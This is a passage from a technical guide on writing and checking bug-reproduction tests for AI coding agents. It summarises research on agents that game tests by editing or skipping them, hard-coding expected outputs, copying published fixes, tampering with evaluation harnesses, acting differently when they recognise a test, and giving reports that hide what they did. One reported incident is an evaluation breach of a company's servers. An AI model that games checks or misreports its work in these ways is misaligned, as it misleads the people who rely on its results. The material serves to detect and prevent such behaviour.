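A test that can't run also fails, so someone who looks only at the result will think it reproduced the bug. Suppose the agent moves the 100 into a new constant, `DISCOUNT_START`, keeps the faulty `>`, and writes this test.

```python
from shop import DISCOUNT_START, price

def test_discount():
    assert price(DISCOUNT_START + 50) == 135
```

The test fails on the old code because it imports a constant that doesn't exist there, and it passes on the new code because `price(150)` was always 135. Undoing the edit makes the test fail again, so it behaves like a fail-to-pass test in every run, but customers with a 100-euro order still pay full price. The only sign of the problem is that the failure message is an import error.

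*A Taxonomy of Failing Bug Reproduction Tests on SWT-Bench* (Filippelli, Taherkhani and colleagues, 2026) covers 994 tests that two tools wrote for real bug reports from Python projects. The tools were the general coding agent OpenHands and the specialised test writer AssertFlip, each run with GPT-4o-mini and GPT-5-mini. Of the 994 tests, 435 failed the benchmark's check, and the paper sorts these failures by cause.

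| What went wrong | Tests |
|---|---|
| The test environment broke before the test could run | 120 |
| The test used a library incorrectly | 101 |
| The test's steps didn't trigger the reported bug | 65 |
| The assertion checked the wrong thing | 58 |
| The input or a mock was wrong | 35 |
| The test expected the right output in a different format | 26 |
| The model misunderstood the requirement | 19 |
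| The tool wrote no test or pointed to a missing file | 11 |

One bug report described a crash in Django, a Python web framework, when a command loads data into a table whose name is an SQL keyword. AssertFlip's test also crashed, but only because it had never created the table. Anyone checking only for a crash would have accepted the test.

AssertFlip first writes a test that passes on the buggy code, which proves that the test can run, and then inverts the assertion. This partly guards against tests that fail only because they can't run. With GPT-5-mini, 1.9% of its tests failed because of environment problems, compared with 7.3% for OpenHands. But a literal inversion only rules out the buggy value. Inverting `price(100) == 100` gives `price(100) != 100`, which a price of 95 euros would satisfy whether or not it is correct.

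Another safeguard is to assert the setup before the result. *ReProAgent* (Zhang, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) shows a test for a Django bug that turned an empty text field into a missing value when the program saved and reloaded a message. The test asserts that the field is empty before saving and again after reloading. When the bug is present, the first assertion passes, which confirms the input, and the second fails.

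It is harder to check automatically that a test fails for the right reason. Fei, Pan and colleagues (2026) explain in *Echo* that bug reports rarely include anything executable that shows this, and that a language model's judgment of it is unreliable. Their tool, Echo, therefore generates a possible fix and checks that the test passes with it. If the test fails both with and without the fix, Echo sends the log back to the model for another attempt. This catches a broken environment, but it can't confirm that the test's assertion is correct, because the generated fix may itself be wrong.

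### A wrong fix that passes the new test

When the test fails, passes and fails again as planned, the agent knows that its fix changes the result of `price(100)` to 90. The 90 comes from the requirement (see the earlier section on deriving expected results), and running the program can't confirm that it is right. The runs also don't test any other order.

An agent might reason that the customer missed out on 10 euros, and write this fix.

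```python
def price(amount):
    if amount >= 100:
        return amount - 10
    return amount
```

On a 100-euro order, 10% and 10 euros are the same amount, so the new test passes. But `price(150)` now returns 140 instead of 135. If the suite already contains `price(150) == 135`, that test passed before the edit and fails after it. Without that test, the agent would replace a fault at one order value with a fault at every order value above 100.

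| Fix | `price(100)`, should be 90 | `price(150)`, should be 135 | `price(99.50)`, should be 99.50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% off from 100 | 90 | 135 | 99.50 |
| 10 euros off from 100 | 90 | 140 | 99.50 |
| 10% off above 99 | 90 | 135 | 89.55 |

The fix in the last row, `if amount > 99`, passes both tests and is correct for every whole-euro order, but it gives a discount on 99.50. The complaint concerned only the upper side of the boundary, so the agent also needs a test just below 100.

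The expected value can also be wrong in the same way as the fix. An agent that believes in a flat discount might write the test `price(150) == 140`. It fails on the old code, which returns 135, passes after the flat-discount fix, and fails again when the agent undoes the fix. In general, a test with expected value e is fail-to-pass on the agent's own fix if

c_old ≠ e and c_new = e

where c_old and c_new are the values that the old and new code return. A fault-revealing test must also pass on a reference version, which the agent doesn't have. Here the older test contradicts the new one, and the agent has to go back to the requirement to see which is right. It shouldn't change the older test just to make the suite pass, a temptation that the next section deals with.

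### How benchmarks score reproduction tests

Researchers can check a test's expected value because they use bugs that developers have already fixed. Most researchers start from SWE-bench, a collection of GitHub issues (bug reports and feature requests) from 12 open-source Python projects. Each issue comes with the old code and the developers' fix, called the gold patch. SWT-Bench, from 2024, adapted SWE-bench into a benchmark for tests. A tool writes tests from the issue and the old code, and the benchmark runs them with and without the gold patch.

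*Multi-SWT-Bench* (2026), which extends the idea to eight programming languages, gives the exact rule. Let R be the old code and R∘X the code after the gold patch X. A test t reproduces the bug if

exec(t, R) = F and exec(t, R∘X) = P

with F for fail and P for pass. A set of tests succeeds if at least one of them does this and all of them pass on the patched code. The second condition penalises false oracles, since a test that rejects the developers' fix spoils the whole set. Details vary between benchmarks. According to *Reproduction Test Generation for Java SWE Issues* (2026), SWT-Bench may run whole test files, while the similar TDD-Bench-Verified runs only the tests that contribute.

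On SWT-Bench Verified, a subset that people have checked by hand, AssertFlip succeeded on 45.5% of the bugs and OpenHands on 62.4%, both with GPT-5-mini. In 2026 Echo reached 66.3% and ReProAgent 70.3%, at an average cost of 14 cents per bug. ReProAgent works in four stages: finding the faulty code, analysing the cause, planning the test, and writing it. On the less carefully filtered SWT-Bench Lite it succeeded on only 58.4%. The highest 2026 result among these studies is 79.0%, from a tool in *Beyond Fail-to-Pass* (2026) running Claude Opus 4.5. (That paper also cites a September 2025 blog post by the company LogicStar, which claims 84% for its own tool.)

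Plain prompting does much worse than these tools built for the task, as Kuang, Tao and colleagues (2026) found in *REAgent* with DeepSeek-V3.2 and Qwen-Plus. Their system first expands the bug report into a structured requirement with entries such as steps to reproduce, expected behaviour and success criteria. It then writes a fix and, separately, ten test scripts. If the fix fails any script, one agent looks for contradictions, omissions and ambiguities in the requirement, and the system revises the requirement, the fix and the tests. A script counts as correct if its reproduction tests fail on the old code and pass with the gold patch, and its regression tests pass on both.

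| Benchmark (100 tasks each) | Model | Plain prompt | REAgent, round 1 | REAgent, round 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Lite | DeepSeek-V3.2 | 16.0% | 26.2% | 46.0% |
| SWE-bench Lite | Qwen-Plus | 15.1% | 22.1% | 56.1% |
| SWE-bench Verified | DeepSeek-V3.2 | 12.9% | 19.9% | 36.8% |
| SWE-bench Verified | Qwen-Plus | 13.3% | 27.4% | 47.7% |
| SWE-bench Pro | DeepSeek-V3.2 | 10.6% | 15.0% | 30.5% |
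| SWE-bench Pro | Qwen-Plus | 10.4% | 23.9% | 44.0% |

On average, the share of correct scripts rises from 13% to about 44% after four rounds, so more than half are still wrong. (The averages in the paper's text differ slightly from those in its table.) The scripts were still useful, because when Kuang and colleagues replaced the test runs with a language model's judgement of the requirement, the system solved 7.7 percentage points fewer issues on average. Ten flawed scripts can still separate better fixes from worse ones if their errors differ, but a developer who keeps just one as a permanent test is more likely to keep an incorrect one.

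### Fail-to-pass tests that accept wrong fixes

Even a test that meets the benchmark's rule can accept a wrong fix, just as `price(100) == 90` accepts the flat discount. *Beyond Fail-to-Pass* describes a bug in which the mathematics library SymPy left out brackets around certain denominators when printing a formula, which changed its meaning. One test checked only that the output differed from the known wrong text, so it accepted both the developers' fix and one that rewrote the formula to avoid the problem but left the faulty check in the code.

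To measure this, the researchers had a model write plausible wrong variants of each gold patch. Some variants hide the symptom, some repair only part of the problem, some detect the test's input, and some substitute a different behaviour. A test's laxity rate is the share of variants that it accepts but the developers' own test rejects. The researchers call a fail-to-pass test lax if its rate is 20.2% or more and rigorous if it is lower. They call a test misaligned if it rejects the gold patch.

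The researchers gave the tests to an agent (OpenHands with GPT-5-mini) and compared its fixes with those it wrote for the same bugs without a test.

| Test given to the agent | Attempts | Correct fixes without the test | Correct fixes with the test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rigorous | 552 | 67.3% | 75.8% |
| Lax | 552 | 69.5% | 69.5% |
| Misaligned | 474 | 44.5% | 40.9% |

Only the rigorous tests helped. The cutoff between rigorous and lax tests is the median, so half of the fail-to-pass tests are lax by definition, and the table doesn't show how many have serious weaknesses. In the last row, the success rate without a test is much lower, which suggests that the bugs with misaligned tests were harder to begin with.

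An agent that writes its own test faces a further problem, because it runs the test against its own fix. The same agent wrote both a fix and a test for 433 bugs, and 166 of the fixes were wrong. In 80 of those cases the test was fail-to-pass on the gold patch, but it had accepted the agent's wrong fix as well. In the other 86 the test was wrong too. Since 120 tests were wrong in total, independent errors would have produced about

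433 × (166/433) × (120/433) ≈ 46

cases with both wrong, so the actual number is 1.87 times as high. This is the same kind of dependence that Knight and Leveson found between separately written programs, and here it probably comes from one misreading of the report. Put differently, the fix was wrong in 26% of the cases with a good test and in 72% of the cases with a bad one.

The paper's own tool, CoHarden, addresses the two weaknesses separately. It writes a test before it can edit any source files, so the initial test can't be based on the fix. Then it improves the fix and the test together for up to five rounds. In each round, a model produces up to 12 wrong variants of the current fix, and CoHarden runs them against the new test and the previous one. If the new test accepts too many variants that the previous one rejected, the agent receives the surviving variants and must tighten the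 test. The researchers also ran the tool with one or both parts switched off.

| Version of the tool | Fail-to-pass tests | Correct fixes |
|---|---|---|
| Neither part | 72.7% | 61.4% |
| Test first only | 82.6% | 61.0% |
| Tightening only | 70.2% | 62.4% |
| Both | 78.9% | 69.4% |

Writing the test first produced many more valid tests but no more correct fixes. Tightening alone hardly helped either, presumably because the test may already share the fix's mistake. Doing both raised correct fixes by 8 points and increased the cost per bug from 56 to 84 cents. However, the share of fail-to-pass tests was 78.9%, down from 82.6% when the test was written first but not tightened, probably because a stricter test is more likely to reject the developers' fix by mistake. A higher benchmark score for tests therefore doesn't always mean that they help more with fixing bugs.

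Once the new test passes, a developer can apply the same idea without the tool by asking for a few wrong fixes that would also pass the test. In the shop example, the flat discount would be an obvious one, and adding `price(150) == 135` would rule it out if the suite lacks that check.

Tests written by people can also accept wrong fixes. SWE-bench judges a fix with the developers' fail-to-pass tests for the issue, plus pass-to-pass tests, which passed before the change and must still pass. Yu, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *UTBoost*, had GPT-4o write additional tests, ran them on agents' accepted fixes and on the gold patches, and reviewed every difference in the results by hand. They found that the original tests were insufficient in 36 tasks. Insufficient tests and errors in the program that reads the test logs had led the benchmark to accept 345 wrong fixes on its Lite and Verified versions,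 with the log-reading errors accounting for 143 of them.

One of the tasks came from seaborn, a Python library for charts. Its curve-fitting function had to handle missing data in x or y, but the developers' test removed values from both at the same positions. An agent's fix dropped the missing values from x and y separately and raised an error if the remaining lengths differed. The fix passed because the lengths were equal in that test. A test with one value missing only from x exposed the fault. As with the 150-euro order, the expected behaviour was clear, but nobody had tested the right input.

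### Do agents' own tests help them fix bugs?

All these studies give an agent a test or require it to write one. *Rethinking the Value of Agent-Generated Tests for LLM-Based Software Engineering Agents* (Chen, Peng and colleagues, 2026) examines what agents do when they can choose whether to write tests. It analyses 3,000 recorded runs, in which six models each attempted the 500 issues of SWE-bench Verified. The models used mini-SWE-agent, a simple program that lets a model run commands in a terminal. Its instructions recommend testing edge cases but leave other testing decisions to the model.

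The researchers counted new Python files whose names mark them as tests, and the statements in those files. A print statement, unlike an assertion, only displays a value for the model to read. The last two columns are averages over the runs that created a test file.

| Model | Issues solved | Runs with a new test file | Assertions per run | Printed values per run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 74.4% | 83.6% | 5.2 | 20.2 |
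| Gemini 3 Pro | 74.2% | 62.0% | 1.5 | 4.5 |
| GPT-5.2 | 71.8% | 2.4% | too few runs | too few runs |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | 63.4% | 97.6% | 3.1 | 20.0 |
| MiniMax M2 | 61.0% | 98.6% | 6.3 | 34.2 |
| DeepSeek v3.2 Reasoner | 60.0% | 88.4% | 3.5 | 17.4 |

GPT-5.2 created test files in only 12 of its 500 runs and scored within three points of the best model, while MiniMax M2 created them in almost every run and solved far fewer issues. The share of runs with test files varied much more between models than between the solved and unsolved issues of any one model. Agents ran their test files more often on issues they failed to solve (6.5 times on average, compared with 4.8 on issues they solved), most likely because they kept trying.

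The files from the five models that wrote enough tests to compare contained 44,196 printed values and 8,796 assertions, about five to one. Most of the prints show a result, an intermediate value or an object's field. A file that only prints has no test oracle of its own. The model reads `100` and decides whether that looks right, and nothing remains that would fail if the bug came back. Such a file also can't be used in the procedure above, because it ends normally on both the old code and the new. Of the assertions, 57% compared a result with one exact expected value, so a wrong expectation in any of them would reject correct code.

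Chen and colleagues then reran four of the models with changed instructions, 2,000 more runs in all. They told GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro to write at least one new test file, and Kimi K2 Thinking and DeepSeek v3.2 Reasoner to write none. "Switched" is the share of issues on which the model changed its behaviour as instructed.

| Model | Instruction | Switched | Issues solved before | Issues solved after | Input tokens |
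|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | write tests | 93.2% | 359 | 359 | +9.0% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | write tests | 36.8% | 371 | 366 | −3.7% |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | write no tests | 68.0% | 317 | 304 | −49.0% |
| DeepSeek v3.2 Reasoner | write no tests | 74.6% | 300 | 291 | −32.9% |

None of the differences in solved issues is statistically significant. GPT-5.2's totals were identical, but it solved 27 issues that it had failed before and failed 27 that it had solved before. One run per condition is not enough to tell how much of that change is due to chance.

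The result doesn't prove that tests are useless. For Kimi K2 Thinking, the data are compatible with anything from a loss of 6.4 percentage points to a gain of 1.2, and both models that stopped writing tests solved somewhat fewer issues. On the 373 issues where DeepSeek stopped writing tests, it lost 49 solutions and gained 28, but this subgroup was chosen after the experiment, so the difference is only suggestive. Agents that wrote no new test files could still run the project's existing tests or quick checks in the terminal, which the researchers didn't count. The benchmark score also doesn't measure the later value of a test that stays in the suite.

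The study also didn't examine whether the new tests were fail-to-pass, so it measures the effect of asking for more test files, not of the six-step procedure. The evidence for carefully made tests is somewhat better. It includes the 8.5-point gain from rigorous tests and an experiment in which Zhang and colleagues gave ReProAgent's tests to another agent, SWE-agent, which then solved 153 issues of SWT-Bench Lite instead of 143. That second gain is small compared with the swings in GPT-5.2's results, but it also favors careful tests. An instruction that only asks an agent to "add tests" will probably use up tokens and produce printouts. It is better to ask for one test based on the bug report, its failure message on the old code, and its result after the fix is undone.

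## Stopping agents from changing the tests or coding to them

If an agent codes a discount as a flat 10 euros and fails the older test `price(150) == 135`, it can go back to the requirement and correct the function. It can also change the test to expect 140, or add a line that returns 135 whenever the order is exactly 150. All three edits make the suite pass, but only the first gives every customer the right price.

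### Why the pass signal becomes a target

A coding agent's loop ends when the tests pass, whether the agent edited the code or the tests, so passing can become the goal in itself. This is an example of Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure stops being a good measure once people aim at it. AI researchers call raising a score in a way that defeats its purpose reward hacking.

Training can strengthen this tendency. Developers train coding models partly by reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts many tasks and training reinforces whatever earned a reward. Gui (2026) points out in *Coding or Cheating?* that the reward is often for passing a test suite. Gui gave models unseen problems in an environment that leaked no answers, and nearly every model still searched the project's history or the disk for the finished solution, mostly on the hardest problems. Gui argues that the models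 learned to do this in training environments that did leak the answer.

Selecting programs by test score can do similar damage even when the agent has already written a real program. *SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) describes a run in which an agent had to build a C compiler. A search program kept many versions and developed the ones that passed the most visible tests. One version was a genuine 7,900-line compiler that passed 53% of the visible tests and 43% of a hidden set. Another was a 2,900-line table that recognised the visible test programs and returned stored answers. It passed 97% of the visible tests and none of the hidden ones, and the search chose it.

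### What to look for in a diff

A diff lists the lines that a change removes (marked with a minus sign) and adds (marked with a plus sign). In the shop, a loosened assertion would look like this:

```diff
-    assert price(100) == 90
+    assert price(100) <= 100
```

The new line accepts the faulty 100 too. A skipped test keeps its old assertion and never runs it:

```diff
+@pytest.mark.skip(reason="unstable")
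 def test_discount_starts_at_100():
```

If the agent skips a test, the test report changes from, say, "41 passed" to "40 passed, 1 skipped", which is easy to overlook. If it deletes the test, the report shows only "40 passed".

Some tests compare the program's output with a stored file, such as a sample receipt. Changing the total in that file from a correct 90.00 to 100.00 has the same effect as editing an assertion, although no test code changes. Many testing tools can rewrite all their stored files with one command, so the wrong total may appear among hundreds of harmless changes.

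Special-casing happens in the program instead of the tests:

```diff
 def price(amount):
+    if amount == 100:
+        return 90
     return amount
```

This version passes `price(100) == 90` but charges full price for an order of 150. If the agent adds the same two lines to the original function with `>`, every price is correct, because that function was wrong only for orders of exactly 100. No test can then fail, but a reviewer should still reject the edit, because if the shop later raises the discount to 15% and someone changes the 0.9 to 0.85, an order of 100 euros will still cost 90.

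More rarely, code may pass a test by changing what counts as equal when the test compares two values, or by counting its calls and returning a different result the second time. A reviewer can recognise these tricks by asking why a pricing function would need its own definition of equality or a call counter.

In *The Verification Horizon* (2026), Alibaba's Qwen team sorted such behaviour into seven classes and ran an automated review of a Qwen-Turbo model's attempts at training tasks built from GitHub projects. Of these attempts, 60.0% passed the tests.

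| Class | What a reviewer would see | Share of attempts | Pass rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Visible-test overfitting | code that branches on test inputs, file names or expected strings | 30.0% | 51.6% |
| Repository-history mining | searches of the project's history for the later fix | 21.1% | 56.6% |
| Evaluator-aware patching | edits justified by what the grader will probably do | 8.8% | 56.4% |
| Evaluation-harness tampering | changes to test selection, timeouts, retries or dependency versions | 8.3% | 41.5% |
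| External fix lookup | web searches for the bug report or its fix | 7.0% | 61.7% |
| Solution artifact retrieval | a copy of the published fix | 4.3% | 72.3% |
| Test-oracle tampering | weaker assertions, new skips, edited expected files | 3.7% | 47.3% |

Attempts that tampered with the tests passed less often than average, perhaps because agents resort to tampering when they are stuck. Copying the published fix was the only behaviour with a pass rate far above average.

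The labels are broad. In the team's example of test-oracle tampering, an agent was told not to change any tests and created a new file in the test folder to reproduce a bug. A new file can affect later runs, but it doesn't weaken any existing test.

### How often agents take the shortcut

On ordinary tasks it is hard to tell a shortcut from a solution. *ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) avoids this problem by using tests that a program cannot pass without violating the task description. The researchers took 349 bug fixes from SWE-bench Verified and 103 hard programming-contest problems from LiveCodeBench, and had a model alter the tests to contradict the descriptions. In the shop example, the requirement would still give 90 and the test would expect 91. A second version of each task kept the correct assertion and added the contradictory one, so that no ordinary program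 could satisfy both. For the bug fixes, the researchers also discarded any altered test that passed on the developers' real fix or on the unchanged code.

The agents could read and edit the tests, and they could submit up to ten times, with feedback on failures. Their instructions told them to follow the description, leave the tests alone, and stop and explain if a test was wrong, so every pass counted as a shortcut.

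GPT-5 passed 76% of the bug-fixing tasks with one altered value and 54% of those with two conflicting assertions. It passed 2.9% of the puzzles with one altered value, where it worked on a single function without tools. On the conflicting tasks, editing the tests accounted for more than 79% of the shortcuts taken by the Claude models and Qwen3-Coder. GPT-5 and o3 also used special-casing, altered comparisons and stored state. Checking only the test files for changes would therefore have missed many of the OpenAI models' shortcuts.

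These rates describe what agents do when the tests contradict the requirement, which is uncommon in everyday work. Shortcuts were much rarer on solvable problems in *EvilGenie* (Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld, 2026), which gave three commercial agents 154 hard LiveCodeBench problems in a folder where they could open and edit the tests. On the 145 problems with sound tests, Codex with GPT-5 hard-coded answers once, Claude Code with Sonnet 4 three times and Gemini CLI with Gemini 2.5 Pro never. On the nine problems with ambiguous or faulty tests, Codex did so four times, Claude Code three times and Gemini CLI twice.

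Newer models have since replaced all of these. *Reward Hacking*, a summary of Anthropic's system card (the safety report that accompanies a model) for Claude Mythos Preview, reports how often models from early 2026 took shortcuts on impossible coding problems. Mythos Preview did so on 37.5% of them, or 20.0% when the prompt warned against it. Claude Opus 4.6 did so on 45.0%, or 37.5% with the warning.

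In *Maintaining Benchmarks Against Increasingly Capable Agents*, Luo, Luu and colleagues (2026) had language models judge 3,810 passing runs from existing benchmarks. The table gives their results on SWE-bench Pro, a set of demanding repository tasks. The last column is the share of passed tasks on which at least one passing run involved deliberate exploitation, usually finding the reference solution in the project's history.

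| Model | Passed tasks compared | Tasks with a confirmed violation |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 49 | 24% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 49 | 73% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 36 | 11% |
| GPT-5.1 | 104 | 2% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 104 | 68% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 96 | 0% |

The rates rose steeply and then fell with the September 2026 models. Part of the fall comes from how the rates are counted, since a model that stops cheating on a task may fail it, which removes the task from the comparison. On the 36 tasks that both Fable models passed, Fable 5's rate was 67%, so most of the fall is real. The agents' access to the network and to project history also differed between models.

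A December 2026 test by the security company Gray Swan covers still newer models. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the test puts each model through 25 scenarios in 11 environments, with five repetitions. Fakti.bg's *Some AI Models Lie to Achieve Higher Scores* gives rates of 0.8% for GPT-6.2 Astra, 4.1% for Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5, 50.9% for Grok 4.7 and 62.8% for Gemini 3.8 Flash. The scenarios cover agents' work in general. In one, an agent had to free up space in a shared cache and deleted a file that another team was using.

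Low rates in a test may not carry over to daily work. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) measured about 10% for Fable 5.2 and about 30% for Opus 5.5 on a different set of tasks. In one environment, Fable 5.2's rate fell from 34% to 7% when the prompt mentioned that the task belonged to a benchmark of agent behaviour. The same sentence barely affected Fable 5.1 (57% and 53%). The author did the work in a few days and calls it very tentative. OpenAI's system card for GPT-6.2, quoted in thezvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, reports that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of recognising tests than its predecessor and was more likely to leave out known obstacles when reporting its work.

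According to Luo and colleagues, METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, reported in 2025 that OpenAI's o3 hacked the reward in 30.4% of runs on one set of tasks and 0.7% on another, possibly because it could see the scoring code only in the first. In 2026, METR examined an incident in which OpenAI agents broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during an evaluation in July. METR concluded that the agents seemed mainly to be trying to find out how the scorer worked.

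### Passing sound tests with the wrong program

An agent can also pass correct tests and still not deliver what the user asked for. In *Building to the Test*, Ma, Kereopa-Yorke and Schultz (2026) had GitHub's Copilot agent rebuild an interactive data table as a reusable library (code that other programs can call). The agent had to switch from React to Angular, both toolkits for building web interfaces. A suite of 222 tests compared the copy with the original by operating a demo page.

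Some agents never had access to the suite. Others could run it as often as they liked and saw each test's name and result, but not its code. Some of the agents with access were also told that the suite was an aid and not the goal. Two models each made three attempts in each of the three conditions, for a total of 18 runs.

The researchers then inspected four features of the table that have to store state: selection, sorting, column resizing and keyboard navigation. The last column shows how many of these features each run implemented in the demo page while the library's version was unused or missing.

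| Model | Test suite | Tests passed (of 222) | Parts built only into the demo (of 4) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | not available | 177, 165, 189 | 0, 0, 0 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | available, with warning | 222, 222, 222 | 0, 0, 0 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | available, no warning | 222, 222, 222 | 0, 1, 3 |
| GPT-5.5 | not available | 148, 166, 173 | 0, 0, 0 |
| GPT-5.5 | available, with warning | 221, 222, 161 | 3, 3, 0 |
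| GPT-5.5 | available, no warning | 222, 221, 221 | 3, 4, 3 |

Without the suite, the agents wrote real but unfinished libraries, while with it they passed nearly everything, but in seven of the twelve runs at least one part worked only in the demo. The GPT-5.5 run with 161 passes never used the suite and delivered a real library. To confirm what they had found by inspection, Ma and colleagues disabled the library's resizing code in two runs that had passed all 29 resizing tests. In one, by GPT-5.5, all 29 still passed, so those passes did not depend on the library's resizing code. In the other, by Claude, 12 failed.

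The agents' reports didn't reveal the problem. In one run, GPT-5.5 reported reusable components for sorting, selection and resizing, but it had delivered a single 1,758-line file and no library. The study covers one task and two models, so it can't show how common this is. It does show that agents can code to a correct test suite, even when they can't see its code, if they can run it repeatedly.

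SpecBench measures the same kind of gap on 30 larger tasks, from a small data parser to an operating-system kernel. The visible tests check one feature at a time, the hidden tests combine features that the specification already requires, and the score is the difference in pass rates:

Δ = (share of visible tests passed) − (share of hidden tests passed)

The largest gap was 21 percentage points among tasks whose reference solution has fewer than 10,000 lines, and 100 points among those with more than 25,000. The 90th percentile of the gap rose by about 27 points for each tenfold increase in size, although size explained only about a fifth of the variation (R² = 0.21).

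SpecBench calls this gap reward hacking, but its inspection found that deliberate exploits were rare. In one database program, four query features worked separately but failed in combination, because the code for one couldn't use the results of another. The program passed every visible test but only 35% of the hidden ones. A hurried human team could make the same mistake without trying to game the tests.

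### Which checks catch it

EvilGenie compared three ways of detecting shortcuts. It held back up to ten tests per problem, watched the test files for changes, and had a language model read each finished solution. People then reviewed the flagged cases.

The study's percentages imply that, on the 145 problems with sound tests, nine solutions passed all the visible tests but failed at least one held-out test. Two of the nine had hard-coded answers, and three used a partial method that happened to work on the visible cases. The other four were honest attempts with a mistake, and each failed only one held-out test. Three more solutions used partial methods but passed the held-out tests too.

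Monitoring the files mostly produced false alarms. For example, Gemini deleted the test script several times, apparently to tidy up, but its solution was correct every time. The reading model worked best. GPT-5 in this role wrongly flagged one legitimate solution and missed no known case. However, there were only 12 genuine cases, and people didn't check everything the detectors had cleared.

Shortcuts are harder to spot in a recorded run when the change spans a large project. Zhong and colleagues had Claude models read recorded runs, and the models caught 86% to 89% of the shortcuts on the puzzles but 42% to 65% on the repository tasks. In one case they missed, the task was to make Django prefer a new option name over an outdated one, but the test had been altered to expect the outdated name. The agent wrote code that preferred the outdated name and justified it as backward compatibility,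 and the model reading the run accepted the explanation.

### Countermeasures and their costs

In ImpossibleBench, making the tests read-only preserved agents' performance on the original, solvable tasks and stopped Claude Opus 4.1 from using its main shortcut, editing the tests. Agents could still special-case the test inputs. The protection has to cover the test code, the stored expected files, and the settings that select which tests run. This is less convenient, because the agent has to ask for a test to be updated when a requirement changes. The agent also needs a separate folder for its own new tests.

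If the agent needs write access to the tests while it works, the developer can make a fresh copy of the finished work and restore the approved tests there before the final run. The label `approved` marks the last version that a person accepted.

```
git diff --stat approved -- tests pytest.ini       # list what changed
git restore --source=approved -- tests pytest.ini  # put the old versions back
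pytest tests
```

The first command matters because the second removes the evidence. Both should run where the agent can't change them or move the label. They take only seconds, but the second also undoes legitimate test updates, so those tests will fail until someone approves the new versions.

**Held-out tests.** These catch special-casing well. If wrong code gives the right answer for a share q of the possible inputs, then k randomly chosen held-out tests all miss the fault with probability

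P(miss) = qᵏ

For whole-euro orders from 1 to 200, the special-cased function above is right up to 100 and wrong beyond it, so q = 0.5 and five random tests miss the fault only 3% of the time. The original fault affects a single order value, so q = 0.995 and twenty random tests miss it 90% of the time. To catch it reliably, someone has to choose the boundary value deliberately.

Held-out tests take time to write, and they stop being held out once the agent can run them after every edit, as the data-table experiment showed. Gui's results are a reason to store them on another machine. Hiding all the tests almost eliminated shortcuts in ImpossibleBench, but the agents also solved fewer of the original tasks. Mixing visible and held-out tests avoids most of that loss, and the developer can return a failure to the agent as a counterexample, as the section on choosing a tester describes. Adding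 harder visible tests is less dependable. In SpecBench it cut the gap for a database from 35 points to 9 but widened the gap for the C compiler by 25 points.

**Permission to stop.** Zhong and colleagues gave the agents a phrase they could use to end the task and call for a human. The table shows the share of contradictory bug-fixing tasks on which each model took a shortcut.

| Model | Strict instructions | Looser instructions | Strict, with a way to stop |
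|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 54% | 66% | 9% |
| o3 | 49% | not reported | 12% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 50% | 55% | much smaller drop than for the others |

On the puzzles with conflicting assertions, wording alone took GPT-5 from 92% to 1%, but o3 still took shortcuts on 33% of them under the strictest prompt. An instruction along these lines would suit the shop:

```
If a test contradicts the requirement, stop. Do not edit the test or
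write code to fit it. Quote the requirement and both expected values,
and leave the test failing.
```

The drawbacks are that agents sometimes stop unnecessarily and someone has to take time to answer them, but agents solved only slightly fewer of the solvable tasks. Meek, Cox and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Realistic Scenarios Through Representation Engineering*, found that written rules against gaming worked well for a Qwen model, but they expect the effect to weaken as a conversation grows and the system shortens its history.

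**Separate approval of test changes.** The agent submits each edit to an existing test as its own change, with a reason, and a person accepts or rejects it separately from the code. This covers all the edits to tests and stored files shown above. Reviewing takes attention, and people will approve edits without reading them if an agent submits dozens a day, so this works best when most tasks need no test edits. The section on reviewing tests by hand describes how people should read these changes.

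Model developers can also penalise cheating during training, as the Qwen team did for runs in which a monitor flagged suspicious searches or copying. On average across three versions of SWE-bench, passes that involved such behaviour fell from 28.6% of attempts to 0.6%, while clean passes rose from 40.2% to 60.5%, so the total pass rate fell from 68.8% to 61.1%. The team used the same monitor for the penalties and the measurements, so a pass that relied on a shortcut the monitor couldn't recognise would count as clean.

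### Legitimate and illegitimate test changes

If a project's tests never change, the behaviour they check can't change either. Suppose the shop decides to start the discount at 120 euros instead of 100. Changing the threshold in the test to 120 can be right or wrong, depending on whether that decision has been announced.

| Edit to a test | Requirement still says 100 | Requirement now says 120 |
|---|---|---|
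| `price(100) == 90` becomes `price(100) == 100` | illegitimate | necessary |
| `price(150) == 135` becomes `price(150) == 150` | illegitimate | illegitimate |
| `price(100) == 90` becomes `price(100) <= 100` | illegitimate | too loose, since the exact price is known |
| `price(100) == 90` becomes `order_price(100) == 90` after a renaming | legitimate | wrong value, since the price is now 100 |

The first row shows why a reviewer can't judge the change from the diff alone. The reviewer also needs the sentence in the requirements that changed, and it has to come from the user, the ticket or the shop's owner. A summary or code comment written by the agent doesn't count. The second row follows the rule for changed requirements from the survey by Barr and colleagues, which keeps the old oracle wherever the change doesn't apply. An order of 150 euros qualifies under both versions, so its test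 must stay as it is.

A test can also be wrong from the start. If someone had merged `price(100) == 100` under the original rule, correcting the expected value to 90 would be legitimate without any new decision. The agent should quote the sentence that the old value violates and ask a person to confirm the correction, because "the test was wrong" is also the usual excuse for an illegitimate edit.

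Sometimes the agent leaves a poor test alone and writes code to match it. The Qwen team found a training task that asked, in five words, for code to delete a dataset. Its test required a confirmation message with a spelling mistake, so a correct program that spells the message correctly fails. An agent that copies the misspelling has coded to the test, but the wording appeared nowhere else. The ambiguous problems in EvilGenie are similar, since several answers are valid but the test accepts only one.

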